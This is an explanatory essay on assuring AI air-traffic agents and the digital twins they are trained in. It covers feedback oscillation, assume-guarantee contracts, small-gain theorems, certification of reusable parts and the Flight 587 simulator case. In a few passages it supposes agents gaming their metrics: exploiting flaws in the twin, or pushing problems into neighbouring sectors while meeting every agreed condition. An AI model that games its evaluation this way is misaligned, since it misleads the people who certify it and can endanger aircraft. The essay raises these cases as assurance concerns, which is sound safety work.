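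The trade magazine Control quotes Leveson as saying that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". She blames growing complexity and tighter coupling between components, which computers and software make worse. She proposes treating safety as a control problem. Analysts first identify limits that the whole system must stay within, such as the minimum distance between aircraft, and then look for ways that instructions, feedback and delays could cause the system to violate them.

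This is a convincing objection to any safety case that rests only on claims that each part works as specified. But it doesn't mean assessors must run every agent with every version of the twin, because engineers can often prevent a whole class of accidents without predicting each one, and they may be able to do so by analysis alone.

A reductionist would go further and argue that a better description of the components is enough to predict the oscillation. The growth rate of 1.22 follows entirely from the size of the correction, the length of the delay and the way the two components are connected. On this view, the component tests missed the oscillation because they measured the wrong properties. If the agent's certificate included its largest correction and the link's certificate included its longest delay, a third person could predict the oscillation without running either component.

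A model built from separately described parts can predict how a whole system behaves. The equation for the toy oscillation, for example, predicts the whole loop exactly. Wagg, Burr and colleagues (2025) argue in *The philosophical foundations of digital twinning* that digital twins are "fundamentally holistic and emergentist", and that reductionist models by definition cannot capture how a whole system behaves. This claim is too strong if it covers every model built from separately described parts.

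The reductionist reply works less well for learned agents. A simple controller has one number for the size of its correction, but a neural network may respond gently in one traffic pattern and sharply in another that looks almost the same. Its developers would need to limit that response in every situation in the operational domain, which may not be possible. Someone also has to list the right properties. A control engineer would readily think of delay, but other relevant properties may become obvious only after the pair has failed. The disagreement with Leveson is therefore mostly practical. Both sides accept that assessors need evidence about how the parts interact, but they differ on how often a calculation can provide it.

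Wagg and colleagues also treat emergence as something a good twin should reproduce. Real traffic may form patterns that no single flight explains, and a twin that shows the same patterns is more faithful. Emergent behaviour is a danger for assurance when it appears only in the twin or only in the real airspace. An agent may learn to rely on behaviour that appears only in the twin, and even a joint test in the twin will miss behaviour that appears only in the real airspace.

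### Pilots and aircraft that oscillate together

The toy loop has a well-documented counterpart in aviation, where a pilot's attempts to steady an aircraft sometimes make it swing more and more. A US military standard, quoted in the Flight Science & Technology Research Group's *Aircraft Pilot Couplings*, defines this pilot-induced oscillation as "sustained or uncontrollable oscillations" that result from the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft. The Wright brothers' aircraft were already prone to it.

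When an aircraft's nose drops, the pilot pulls back on the stick. If the aircraft responds late, the pilot pulls harder. By the time the nose rises, the pilot has pulled too hard and has to push forward, again too late and too hard. The filters and computers in electronic flight controls can add to the delay. In October 1977, the Space Shuttle test vehicle Enterprise pitched and rolled as its pilot tried to land on a runway in California, and it bounced before coming down safely. Engineers traced part of the problem to delays in its control system.

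The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) studied such events under the broader name of aircraft-pilot coupling, which it defines as unwanted motions that originate in abnormal interactions between the aircraft and the pilot. The simplest oscillations occur when the aircraft and pilot both respond roughly in proportion to their inputs, as the agent does in the toy example. The mildest events are brief wobbles that the pilot easily corrects, but the Council attributes accidents in military aircraft to harmful coupling and reports that coupling contributed to some civilian incidents.

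The investigating committee believed that most severe events blamed on pilot error happened because the coupling misled the pilot. The National Research Council explains that analysts can often work out afterwards what the pilot should have done, but a pilot usually can't find and carry out those actions in time. Investigators could make the same mistake with an AI agent. They would see a series of bad instructions in its records and might blame the agent without asking how the delay had affected the information it received.

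The same report describes the pilot as having to overcome "aircraft design deficiencies", which supports the sceptic's objection. Once engineers understood the coupling, they could treat a tendency to oscillate as a fault in the aircraft and write requirements against it. But they had to study pilots and aircraft together to learn what to require.

An airspace agent would probably not oscillate so quickly, because it gives pilots instructions that are usually minutes apart, whereas a pilot moves the controls continuously. A slower loop can still be unstable, but people have more time to notice and step in.

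Project Bluebird has not reported an equivalent event, and neither Keane and colleagues nor Pepper and colleagues describe a case of emergent behaviour between the twin and an agent. The nearest published example is the early trial in which an agent lacked processing power, but that is an ordinary resource shortage. The robots that slid along walls and the simulated creatures that drifted across the ground came closer to emergence, because the agents' behaviour made the flaw matter, but they were in research simulators rather than operational twins.

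### Neighbours that cannot react

The London twin replays traffic outside the simulated sectors, so neighbouring controllers cannot respond to the agent. Pepper and colleagues add that the twin keeps simulating any aircraft that has entered a simulated sector until it leaves the airspace altogether. If the agent hands over an aircraft late and too high, the aircraft flies on into a sector where the rest of the traffic follows a recording. No controller there will move another flight out of its way, call the agent's sector to complain or refuse to accept the next aircraft.

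In real operations, those reactions would change the agent's traffic a few minutes later. Replay removes this feedback, so even a joint test of the agent and the twin could miss a problem that depends on it. Removing the feedback could also raise or lower the agent's score. A real neighbour might make the task easier than in the twin by slowing incoming aircraft when the agent is busy, or harder by refusing aircraft that arrive at the wrong level.

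An agent might also learn to keep its own sector orderly by passing its problems to the next one. The twin's metrics would detect the crudest version, because they measure whether each aircraft leaves at the agreed level and close enough to the agreed point. They might not detect an agent that meets every agreed condition but delivers six aircraft to the next sector within two minutes.

The London twin's lack of reaction is a documented part of its design, but how much it distorts an agent's results is unknown, since the project's papers give no measurement. The comparable effect in Wang and colleagues' retail trial was slight, but it may be larger in airspace, because controllers in adjacent sectors deliberately adjust to one another. The twin lets people control adjacent sectors while an agent is running, so Bluebird could measure the effect by giving the agent the same traffic with replayed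 neighbours and then with human ones.

### A twin that learns from its agent's decisions

A twin that keeps learning from live data can form a slower loop with the agent. The agent plans with the twin's predictions and directs real aircraft. Those flights produce new data, which the developers use to update the twin, and the updated predictions change what the agent does next.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse models whose predictions influence the data that later versions learn from. Let θ stand for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. Developers who repeatedly retrain it choose

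θ_new = the settings with the lowest average error on data from D(θ_old).

The researchers prove that this process settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is well behaved enough. If the data respond too strongly, each retraining may make the model swing back and forth or move further away, like the aircraft in the toy example. They show both outcomes with simulated loan applicants who adjust their details to suit a credit-scoring rule.

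Even a process that settles may reach a model that fits the data its own use produces but is not the best model. Suppose the twin wrongly predicts that a steep descent will fail half the time. The agent then avoids steep descents, so no new flights contradict the prediction. The twin becomes more accurate about the descents the agent prefers, so a routine audit on recent traffic shows an improvement. The error would still affect another agent that often needed steep descents.

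In airspace, this loop is still hypothetical. Keane and colleagues expect their twin to take in live data, but no Bluebird agent directs real aircraft. A shadow trial would not create the loop, because human controllers would still direct the flights that supplied the new data. The loop would begin only if pilots acted on an agent's instructions or controllers followed its advice. Even then, human-controlled flights might provide enough contrary evidence to correct the twin, as long as the agent handled only a small share of the traffic.

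### Several agents and several twins

The published grades for Hawk and Falcon come from exercises in which one agent controlled one training sector. In real operations, Pepper and colleagues write, controllers usually combine the basic London sectors into between 5 and 15 larger ones, each with one tactical controller. Project Bluebird aims to run trials with several agents in several real sectors, and its twin already supports such scenarios.

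Copies of the same agent could cause trouble by responding in the same way. Suppose two copies see that a sector between them is quiet, and each sends ten extra aircraft into it. A few minutes later, both see that the sector is full and send their traffic elsewhere, so it becomes quiet again. Each agent made a sensible choice for the traffic it saw. A test with one agent would add only ten aircraft to the sector, which might easily have room for them.

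Much simpler programs have produced absurd results by reacting to each other. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two online booksellers were offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, slightly undercutting it. The other program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Either rule would have produced a stable, fairly reasonable price against a competitor whose price was fixed. Together, the two rules multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27, in every round, and the higher price passed $23 million before somebody intervened.

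Interaction effects also appear in larger simulated populations. Bedau describes a model by Norman Packard in which simple agents compete for resources, so each one changes the conditions for the rest. When the agents could also pass on their own mutation rates, those rates tended to fall to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, although nothing in the program set that range. After the researchers scrambled the agents' genes, the rates rose and later fell again. This behaviour was harmless, and even useful in the model, but the researchers found it only by running the whole population.

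Connected twins could raise similar problems. Keane and colleagues expect the question of separate assurance to return if their twin has to work with twins of airports or of the lower airspace around London. For example, an airport twin might predict a free landing slot and request an earlier arrival for one aircraft. If the en route agent speeds that aircraft up and several other agents do the same for their own flights, the airport twin might then predict congestion and request that all the flights slow down. Each twin's forecast could be accurate for the traffic data it had received. Keane and colleagues also warn that agents may significantly affect the safety and performance requirements of the systems that supply their data. A radar feed that is fast enough for a human controller might therefore be too slow for an agent.

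## Under what conditions does checking the parts suffice?

Checking the twin and the agent separately is enough if each one guarantees everything the other relies on and somebody confirms this before connecting them. Computer scientists have worked out the logic of such guarantees in detail, and car and aircraft makers already reuse certified parts on this basis. The same logic would work for a twin and an agent. Finding the evidence is harder, because a guarantee has to hold in every permitted case, while most tests of twins and agents measure averages.

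### Assumptions and guarantees

A contract states what a component guarantees, provided its surroundings meet stated assumptions. Hardly any component works in all surroundings, so a contract nearly always needs assumptions. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the computer scientist Amir Pnueli with turning this observation into a method, assume-guarantee reasoning. In its simplest form:

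1. One component always guarantees A.
2. The other component guarantees P whenever A holds.
3. Therefore the pair guarantees P.

Suppose a pump always delivers at least 10 litres of water a minute, and a radiator keeps an engine below 100 degrees whenever it receives at least 10 litres a minute. Together they keep the engine below 100 degrees, and two engineers could check the pump and the radiator independently.

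*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that, for programs that exchange messages, this rule never leads to a false conclusion, and that whenever a pair has property P, some assumption A can be used to prove it. The proof of the second result uses a full description of the first component as A. An assessor saves no work by using an assumption that detailed, so separate assurance is useful only when A is much simpler than the component that satisfies it.

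### A contract for the twin and the agent

Suppose an agent uses the twin's predictions to keep aircraft apart horizontally, and let D be the domain that both certificates cover. The contract has two parts:

- Twin: inside D, each aircraft's true position is always less than 0.5 nautical miles from its predicted position.
- Agent: the traffic stays inside D, and every pair of aircraft stays at least 6.5 nautical miles apart in the predictions.

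Each aircraft in a pair may be up to 0.5 miles closer to the other than predicted, so the true separation is at least

6.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5.5 nautical miles,

which is above the required 5.

This argument does not depend on how the agent works, so the same twin certificate would serve any agent that meets the second part. With the five agents and four yearly releases in the earlier example, assessors would need nine certificates instead of twenty joint cases, plus a quick check that each pair's numbers fit. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) formally defines contracts with adjustable parameters, which make that check simple. If the twin's error limit is e and the agent keeps a predicted separation of s, the true separation is at least s − 2e. A new release with an error limit of 0.7 miles would still leave 5.1 miles of separation. A limit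 of 0.8 would leave only 4.9, so the assessor would have to reject the pair or require wider gaps.

With a separation of 6.5 miles instead of 5, the agent can fit fewer aircraft into a sector, because the circle around each one has 69% more area. A joint test might show that one agent is safe with smaller gaps, but a contract for all agents has to allow for both aircraft's positions being wrong by the maximum amount in the worst direction.

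### When each guarantee assumes the other

The twin's predictions are reliable only while the traffic is inside D, and the agent can keep the traffic inside D only if the predictions are reliable. Such circular promises can be worthless. Two drivers facing each other on a narrow road could each promise to reverse if the other does, and both would keep their promises by never moving. Similarly, "the twin is accurate if the agent stays in D" and "the agent stays in D if the twin is accurate" are both true when the twin is inaccurate and the agent leaves D. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that the simple rule above does not support circular reasoning.

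An assessor can avoid the circular argument by taking one radar cycle at a time. The traffic has to start inside D. If it has been inside D so far, the twin must predict the next cycle to within 0.5 miles. If the prediction is that accurate, the agent's instructions must keep the traffic inside D for the next cycle. Neither component can then be the first to fail. The agent also needs a margin at the edge of D, because an aircraft that appears to be just inside may be half a mile outside.

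This works for claims that something bad never happens, because any failure would have a first moment. It doesn't prove that something good will eventually happen, such as every aircraft reaching its exit. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) gives a circular rule for systems that involve chance, which also requires one component to satisfy the initial assumption without relying on the other.

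### How the contract can fail

The contract requires a limit on the twin's error, which an average doesn't provide. If the average position error is 0.1 miles, up to a fifth of the errors could be 0.5 miles or more. Keane and colleagues rely mainly on mean errors for the most likely trajectories. For operational use, they suggest Value at Risk instead, a value that the error stays below in a stated share of cases. This would be much closer to what the contract needs, but the chance that at least one aircraft exceeds the limit can grow with the number of aircraft. If a limit holds 99.9% of the time for each aircraft, it could fail for at least one of 30 aircraft up to 3% of the time.

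The limit must also specify how far ahead the twin predicts. Keane and colleagues plan to measure errors over a single radar cycle and over the interval from one clearance to the next, which varies in length. The twin's mean airspeed error for descending Boeing 737-800s, about 17 knots, would exceed the half-mile allowance in less than two minutes if it persisted as a ground-speed error.

An agent that leaves D breaks the contract differently. The twin's predictions may still be right, but nobody has guaranteed them, so the calculation no longer gives any minimum separation. It is hard to decide where D ends. Keane and colleagues suggest grouping similar records into clusters and drawing the tightest convex boundary around each cluster, but such a boundary encloses everything between the recorded points, including combinations that never occurred. D must also cover the agent's instructions,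 because an agent could keep every aircraft at familiar heights and speeds while giving unfamiliar sequences of clearances. Tests in the twin can reveal some departures from D, since the first departure begins inside D, where the twin is accurate. But these tests cover only the scenarios that somebody ran, so operators would also need to monitor the agent in service.

D may also leave out a variable that matters, such as delay. Suppose the predictions reach the agent one six-second radar cycle late. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 400 knots close by 1.33 nautical miles in that time, so the true separation could be as small as

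5.5 − 1.33 = 4.17 nautical miles.

Both certificates would be correct, as with the late corrections in the earlier toy example. Once somebody has thought of delay, they can easily fix the contract by stating a maximum delay and requiring a larger predicted separation.

### Limiting feedback with the small-gain theorem

Control engineers have a separate test for feedback loops, the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a disturbance. If two stable components have gains whose product is less than 1, the loop they form is also stable.

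To see why, let d be the size of a disturbance that enters the loop from outside, and let e be the largest total disturbance at that point. Whatever comes back around the loop has passed through both components, so it is at most g₁·g₂·e. Therefore

e ≤ d + g₁·g₂·e, which gives e ≤ d / (1 − g₁·g₂).

If the product of the agent's gain and the twin's gain is 0.8, the loop magnifies a disturbance at most fivefold. Separate teams could measure the two gains, and someone else could multiply them. In *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems*, Ingalls says that checking a combination of stable systems this way is perhaps the theorem's most common use.

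The same calculation can settle some circular contracts. Suppose the twin's error e grows with m, the sharpness of the agent's aircraft manoeuvres, and the agent manoeuvres more sharply when the error is larger. The two certificates might give the bounds e ≤ 0.3 + 0.5m and m ≤ 0.4e. Substituting the second into the first gives e ≤ 0.3 + 0.2e, so the error is at most 0.375 miles, which is within the contract's limit. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) cites a small-gain theorem by Kim, Arcak and Seshia for contracts with parameters.

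A gain below 1 around the loop is sufficient for stability, but many good systems do not meet this condition. Suppose an aircraft's speed error x shrinks by 10% each cycle on its own, and the agent's correction removes a further 0.5x:

x_next = 0.9x − 0.5x = 0.4x.

The error disappears quickly. But a constant push of one unit would build up in the aircraft's speed to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 units, so the aircraft's gain is 10. The agent's gain is 0.5 and the product is 5, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If the agent instead pushes in the wrong direction, the error is multiplied by 1.4 each cycle and grows without limit, although both gains are unchanged. An assessor who knows only the gains can't tell these two agents apart and has to reject both. *When Small Gain Meets Small Phase* (2022) presents the gain condition alongside one based on phase, which roughly describes the timing of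 a component's response. If certificates also recorded timing, an assessor could therefore approve some loops that fail the gain test.

*A Small-Gain Theorem for a Wide Class of Feedback Systems* notes that the small-gain condition holds automatically when one component has no influence on the other. The London twin's replayed neighbours don't react to the agent, so they meet the condition even if real neighbours would make the loop unstable.

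With more than two components, checking each pair is not enough. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, give a condition on all the gains together. If three sectors each pass on 0.6 of any disturbance to each of the other two, every pair passes the test, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is below 1. But if all three start with a disturbance of 1, each receives 0.6 from each of the other two, or 1.2 in total, so the disturbances grow by 20% a round.

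The theorem is probably more useful for traffic flows between sectors than for individual instructions. Moving an aircraft a few feet may reverse an agent's choice between a left and a right turn. Near the point where the choice reverses, the ratio of the change in instruction to the change in position has no finite bound.

### How industry certifies parts for reuse

Carmakers buy many electronic parts that suppliers designed before they knew which car would contain them. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what the part's supplier must assume, including timing limits, interfaces and the safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. The supplier records these assumptions in a safety manual, which also explains how the carmaker must configure and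 test the part. In *SEooC*, the certification firm Xefracert tells the company that integrates the part to verify that the assumptions hold in its own system.

Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* gives examples of assumptions for a software element, such as the type of microcontroller and the presence of a timer. An engineer can check these in an afternoon, and the supplier also provides tests to confirm that the software behaves identically after integration. The assumption that an agent will stay inside D is much harder to check, because it concerns the agent's behaviour over thousands of hours. Even for ordinary car parts, *Systematic application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC* criticises ISO 26262 for lacking a systematic process.

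Aircraft makers use a similar approach for integrated modular avionics, in which many functions share computers. The industry guidance is DO-297, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to apply it in *Integrated Modular Avionics Development* (2010). The FAA distinguishes acceptance of a module, an application, a whole system and its installation. A manufacturer can obtain an acceptance letter for one component and reuse the component later, but the FAA's airworthiness approval also covers integrating the system for installation in an aircraft or engine.

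This approach saves work. According to *AMC 20-170* (2018), the equivalent document from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, engineers do not verify all the integrated software together, which they would do if each function had its own computer. This is possible because the shared computer gives each application its own memory and time slots, which stop a fault in one from disturbing another. Nobody can isolate a twin and an agent this way, because the agent's instructions are supposed to change what the twin does next.

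Parts transfer most easily to a new system when they interact with the rest of it in simple ways. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes a speech-to-digital-data module that the FAA accepted as a reusable component. Rockwell Collins moved the module from a prototype radio to a new one, which was later certified on a Boeing 737-800. Speech quality may affect how often a pilot asks for a repeat, but the module still responds to a given sound in the same way.

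DO-330, the aviation industry's guidance on qualifying software tools, is a closer analogy for the twin. It distinguishes tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's software from tools that could only fail to detect one, and calls for stronger evidence for the first kind. A twin that trains agents would likewise need stronger evidence than one that only tests them. A supplier can prepare much of the evidence in advance, but qualification applies to a stated use in a particular project, so the project team must show that its use matches the one the supplier assumed.

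Modular safety cases apply the same idea to the argument. The team responsible for each component writes a module with its own claims and evidence, and a further argument covers how one module's claims support another's. Keane and colleagues mention that modules would allow nested assurance cases, but leave this outside the scope of their work. An agent's module could contain a claim of safe separation that depends on the claim about position error in the twin's module. Whoever joins the modules has to check that their contexts agree. The contexts do not yet fully agree for Hawk and Falcon, whose grades come from the training sector, not real airspace.

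### Contracts for learned components

The best-studied aviation example with a learned component is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A simple controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

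Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed the whole loop without modelling the camera or looking inside the network. They ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network recognised this 67.5% of the time, but mistook it for a left heading in 30.4% of cases and a right heading in 2.1%. They then replaced the camera and network with these probabilities, using five positions and three headings. This allowed a program to calculate in less than 0.1 seconds the chance that the aircraft would leave the permitted range over 30 steps.

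This kind of separate assurance is useful because the calculation does not grow with the size of the network. But the probabilities are estimated from a limited number of images. When the researchers included the uncertainty in these estimates, the calculation could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also assumed that future images would come from the same fixed distribution as the test images.

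The network's average accuracy hid large differences between positions. It recognised the central position 84% of the time but the far-left position only 25% of the time, probably because most of its training images showed the aircraft near the centreline. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) likewise found that most of the failures that the vision component added to a taxiing system occurred near the edges of the runway.

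Another approach is to start from the controller and derive what the network must get right. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this to the taxiing system. It treats the network's estimates as if they could be arbitrarily wrong, so any restriction needed for safety becomes an explicit assumption. This approach doesn't rely on average accuracy, but someone still has to show that the real network meets the assumption.

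Lighting turned out to be a missing variable in the earlier analysis. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the highest probability of straying too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that almost always started in the centre and pointing straight ahead:

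| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

An assessor who used the pooled figure would overstate the risk in good light by a factor of ten and greatly understate it in the dark. The same mistake could occur in an airspace certificate that pools calm and stormy days.

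Watson and colleagues also proved a rule for longer journeys. If each period has a failure probability of at most ε, and the aircraft ends each successful period in a condition that the next one allows, then the probability of failure over k periods is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The rule holds for any order of lighting conditions. But with ε at 1%, the limit for 100 periods is already 63%. The calculations took about 80 seconds for the taxiing system and about six minutes for a model race car. The car moved on a grid of 15 by 17 squares with eight possible headings, and its network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons.

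*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, tests and suppliers' guarantees. If separate evidence shows that one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This bound does not require failures to be independent, so it remains valid when one cause affects both components.

Their main example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee. The system takes the middle of the three readings, so the result is accurate whenever the radar and laser both are, no matter how wrong the camera is. This proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, which let the researchers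 spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours of testing, they could guarantee a safe distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the manufacturers' guarantees. Fifteen minutes of testing with the guarantees gave a stronger result than eight hours without them.

The team also analysed a drone flying along a wall in wind, where proofs and assumed guarantees covered 53% of the situations. The researchers took a long time to write the braking system's proofs by hand, but an AI coding tool wrote the drone's in a few minutes and a separate program checked them. Contracts may therefore come to take much less effort to use, at least for components simple enough for a formal proof.

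These results show that contracts can work when placed around a learned component, although the systems were small and Vin and colleagues describe both examples as simplified. Each analysis covered a single controlled vehicle, whereas an airspace agent may have to direct 30 aircraft at once. A safety level of 94.59% would be far too low to keep aircraft apart. Vin and colleagues also tested their systems in simulation and modelled the braking sensors by adding artificial errors to the true distance. Their probabilities apply to real roads only if the simulation represents those roads well, which a twin's certificate would have to establish.

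## What happened when simulators were approved on their own?

Regulators have approved simulators separately from their users for decades, and this has mostly worked. The FAA qualifies flight simulators without asking which pilots will train in them. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials of insulin-dosing software. These precedents support approving a twin on its own, but the simulator's approval was not enough in either case. Pilots also flew real aircraft with colleagues watching, and dosing software still needed trials in people. Even with such checks, an unrealistic exercise in a qualified flight simulator may have contributed to the crash of American Airlines Flight 587, which killed 265 people.

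### How a flight simulator qualifies

Until 1980, US airlines could use simulators to supplement training in the aircraft but not to replace it, according to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). This changed after simulators had improved. Airlines can now do up to 100% of the required training, testing and checking in a simulator, depending on its qualification level.

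*In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, describes how flight simulators are evaluated. In objective tests, engineers use the simulator to repeat manoeuvres already flown in the real aircraft, and the two sets of measurements must agree within published tolerances. In a subjective evaluation, assessors compare the simulator with the aircraft over a much wider range of conditions, close to those of normal flying. The FAA re-evaluates each simulator every year.

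A device that passes receives a Statement of Qualification. Under the current rule in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the statement names the organisation responsible for the device and the make, model and series of aircraft it simulates. The 2008 edition of the FAA rule also requires the statement to give the device's level and the training tasks it covers, except any that have not been tested. A later version lets a device that qualified before 31 May 2016 keep its original qualification basis as long as it still meets the same standards, which the FAA applies "regardless of sponsor". A change of pilots does not require a simulator to be requalified.

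This works partly because pilots have experience of real aircraft, so they may notice when a simulated one responds oddly. They also have few chances to adapt to the simulator's flaws. In 2001, an American Airlines A300 pilot spent about eight hours in the simulator every nine months for recurrent training, which would add up to about 320 hours over a 30-year career. At 50 times real speed, an agent in the London twin could handle 320 hours of traffic in less than seven hours, and a learning algorithm would reinforce any habit that raised the agent's score.

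Someone else also examines the pilot. If the examination is also in a simulator, it may not reveal a bad habit the simulator encouraged. But pilots then fly real aircraft alongside colleagues, who may notice the habit and object.

### The exercise behind the heavy jet

On 12 November 2001, Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York for Santo Domingo and flew into the wake of a Japan Air Lines jet. In under seven seconds, the first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other several times. The pedals move the rudder, the surface on the tail fin that turns the nose left or right. These reversals made the aircraft slide increasingly sideways, until the load on the fin was about twice the highest load its designers expected in service. The fin broke off, and all 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

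The wake had disturbed the aircraft only slightly. The NTSB found that if the first officer had stopped moving the pedals at any time before the fin failed, the aircraft would have steadied itself.

American Airlines had trained him to recover from extreme attitudes in its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program. In one simulator exercise, instructors told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet. The simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled that far, the software suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. Pilots didn't know this, and instructors told them to react quickly.

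The scenario was unrealistic for such a large aircraft. In reports of wake encounters between 1988 and 1999, pilots of large airliners usually estimated a maximum bank of 30 degrees or less, and none reported more than 60.

Investigators later asked six pilots to fly the exercise with four prescribed combinations of control wheel and rudder, ranging from partial wheel and no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank for each combination was between 104 and 107 degrees, so a pilot could apply full rudder in the simulator without seeing any harm. The NTSB reasoned that pilots might learn to hold the controls fully over while waiting for the aircraft to respond. This resembles simulator exploitation, except that the pilots were responding sensibly to an exercise their employer had designed.

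The simulator also had an ordinary fidelity error. Its software made the control cables too stretchy, so the rudder pedals moved too far. At 240 knots, the pedals in the real aircraft should have stopped at 7.9 degrees, but pilots making full inputs in the simulator pushed them to between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees. Some of the pilots said they hadn't felt the pedals pass a stop.

#### What the qualification covered

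The FAA had last evaluated the airline's A300 simulator on 7 September 2001, about nine weeks before the accident. The standard tests did not include extreme rolls, and the manufacturers had supplied no flight data for them. The FAA also set no limits beyond which a simulator no longer counted as a valid copy of the aircraft. In a bulletin, it left each airline to check that its simulators could support this kind of training.

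American Airlines maintained that its exercises stayed within valid simulator data and that it had not changed the manufacturers' aerodynamic tables. Even if both statements were true, the exercise would still be misleading because the software suppressed the pilot's controls, and a certificate for the simulator's equations does not cover a scenario that overrides them.

An FAA inspector had approved the airline's training in these manoeuvres. But the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) points out that inspectors approved such programmes without guidance from the agency's training experts. Separate approvals therefore covered the device, the course and the pilot, but none established that the device was suitable for this exercise.

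Several people who looked at the whole programme saw a danger. In May 1997, a senior manager at American Airlines warned that the airline's simulators did not accurately reproduce the aircraft's behaviour at high angles of attack (when the wing meets the air at a steep angle). He thought the training was "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. That August, representatives of Boeing, Airbus and the FAA called the programme "excellent" but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. The airline replied that it did not teach pilots to use "rudder first" or "rudder only". In its training video, it also taught them to apply small amounts of rudder smoothly. These critics compared what instructors taught with how the real aircraft would respond, a comparison that a check of the simulator alone would not include.

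#### How much the training explains

The NTSB concluded only that the exercise "could have caused" the first officer to exaggerate the danger of wakes and to develop the wrong responses. He had taken the simulator training four times. Evidence also suggests that he thought the airline wanted him to use the rudder. On a 1997 flight in a Boeing 727, he had reacted to a wake with rapid, alternating full rudder. When the captain questioned this, the first officer insisted that he was following the programme's instructions.

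The classroom training may have contributed more to that incident than the simulator did. The first officer attended the ground course in March 1997 but did not take the simulator part until November, so the flight may have come between the two. He also seems to have had a tendency to overreact. The 727 captain said he had never seen another pilot respond to a wake that way.

The captain advised him to be less aggressive with the rudder. On a later flight, the captain saw him use it quickly again, though apparently not to its limit. The habit had become visible in real flying, but this informal advice did not reliably correct it.

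Airline pilots also had little experience in real aircraft that could have corrected a false impression of what full rudder does at 240 knots. They normally use large amounts of rudder only at low speeds, to line up with the runway in a crosswind or to control the aircraft after an engine failure.

The rudder system made the misunderstanding worse. As the A300-600 flies faster, its pedals move less far before reaching their stops. At 240 knots, they reached the stops after about 30% of the movement pilots saw during rudder checks on the ground. The first officer may therefore have thought he was using about a third of the available rudder when he was using all of it. The pedals also took less force to move than those of any other airliner the investigators compared. The system met every certification standard, but the standards did not cover alternating full inputs.

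The investigators analysed the final seconds as a possible case of aircraft-pilot coupling, the kind of unstable loop that the National Research Council had described. The first officer may have blamed the wake for motion that his own inputs were causing, and tried to correct each swing with another input.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the separation of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" use of the rudder pedals. It listed characteristics of the rudder system and elements of the airline's training programme as contributing factors, in that order. Two of the five board members wanted to list the training first, arguing that the rudder system had not been an issue in some 16 million hours of testing and operation until a pilot trained in the programme flew the aircraft.

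Their argument is open to doubt. In 1991, five years before the airline began developing its programme, an Interflug A310 stalled repeatedly near Moscow. The load on its fin, which had the same structure as the A300-600's, reached 1.55 times the design limit after repeated rudder movements. Overall, the evidence suggests that the simulator exercise was one of several influences on the accident.

#### Repairing the training

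After the accident, American Airlines stopped describing the exercise as a departure behind a heavy jet. Instructors now put the simulated aircraft into an unusual attitude and freeze it so that the pilot can study the situation before recovering. The NTSB also suggested that simulators without motion, or simple computer displays, might be better for this training because they were less likely to teach something false. The NTSB uses the term "negative training" for training that leaves people performing worse in real operations than if they had received none. A simulator's realism can make this more likely if it leads pilots to trust a part that is wrong.

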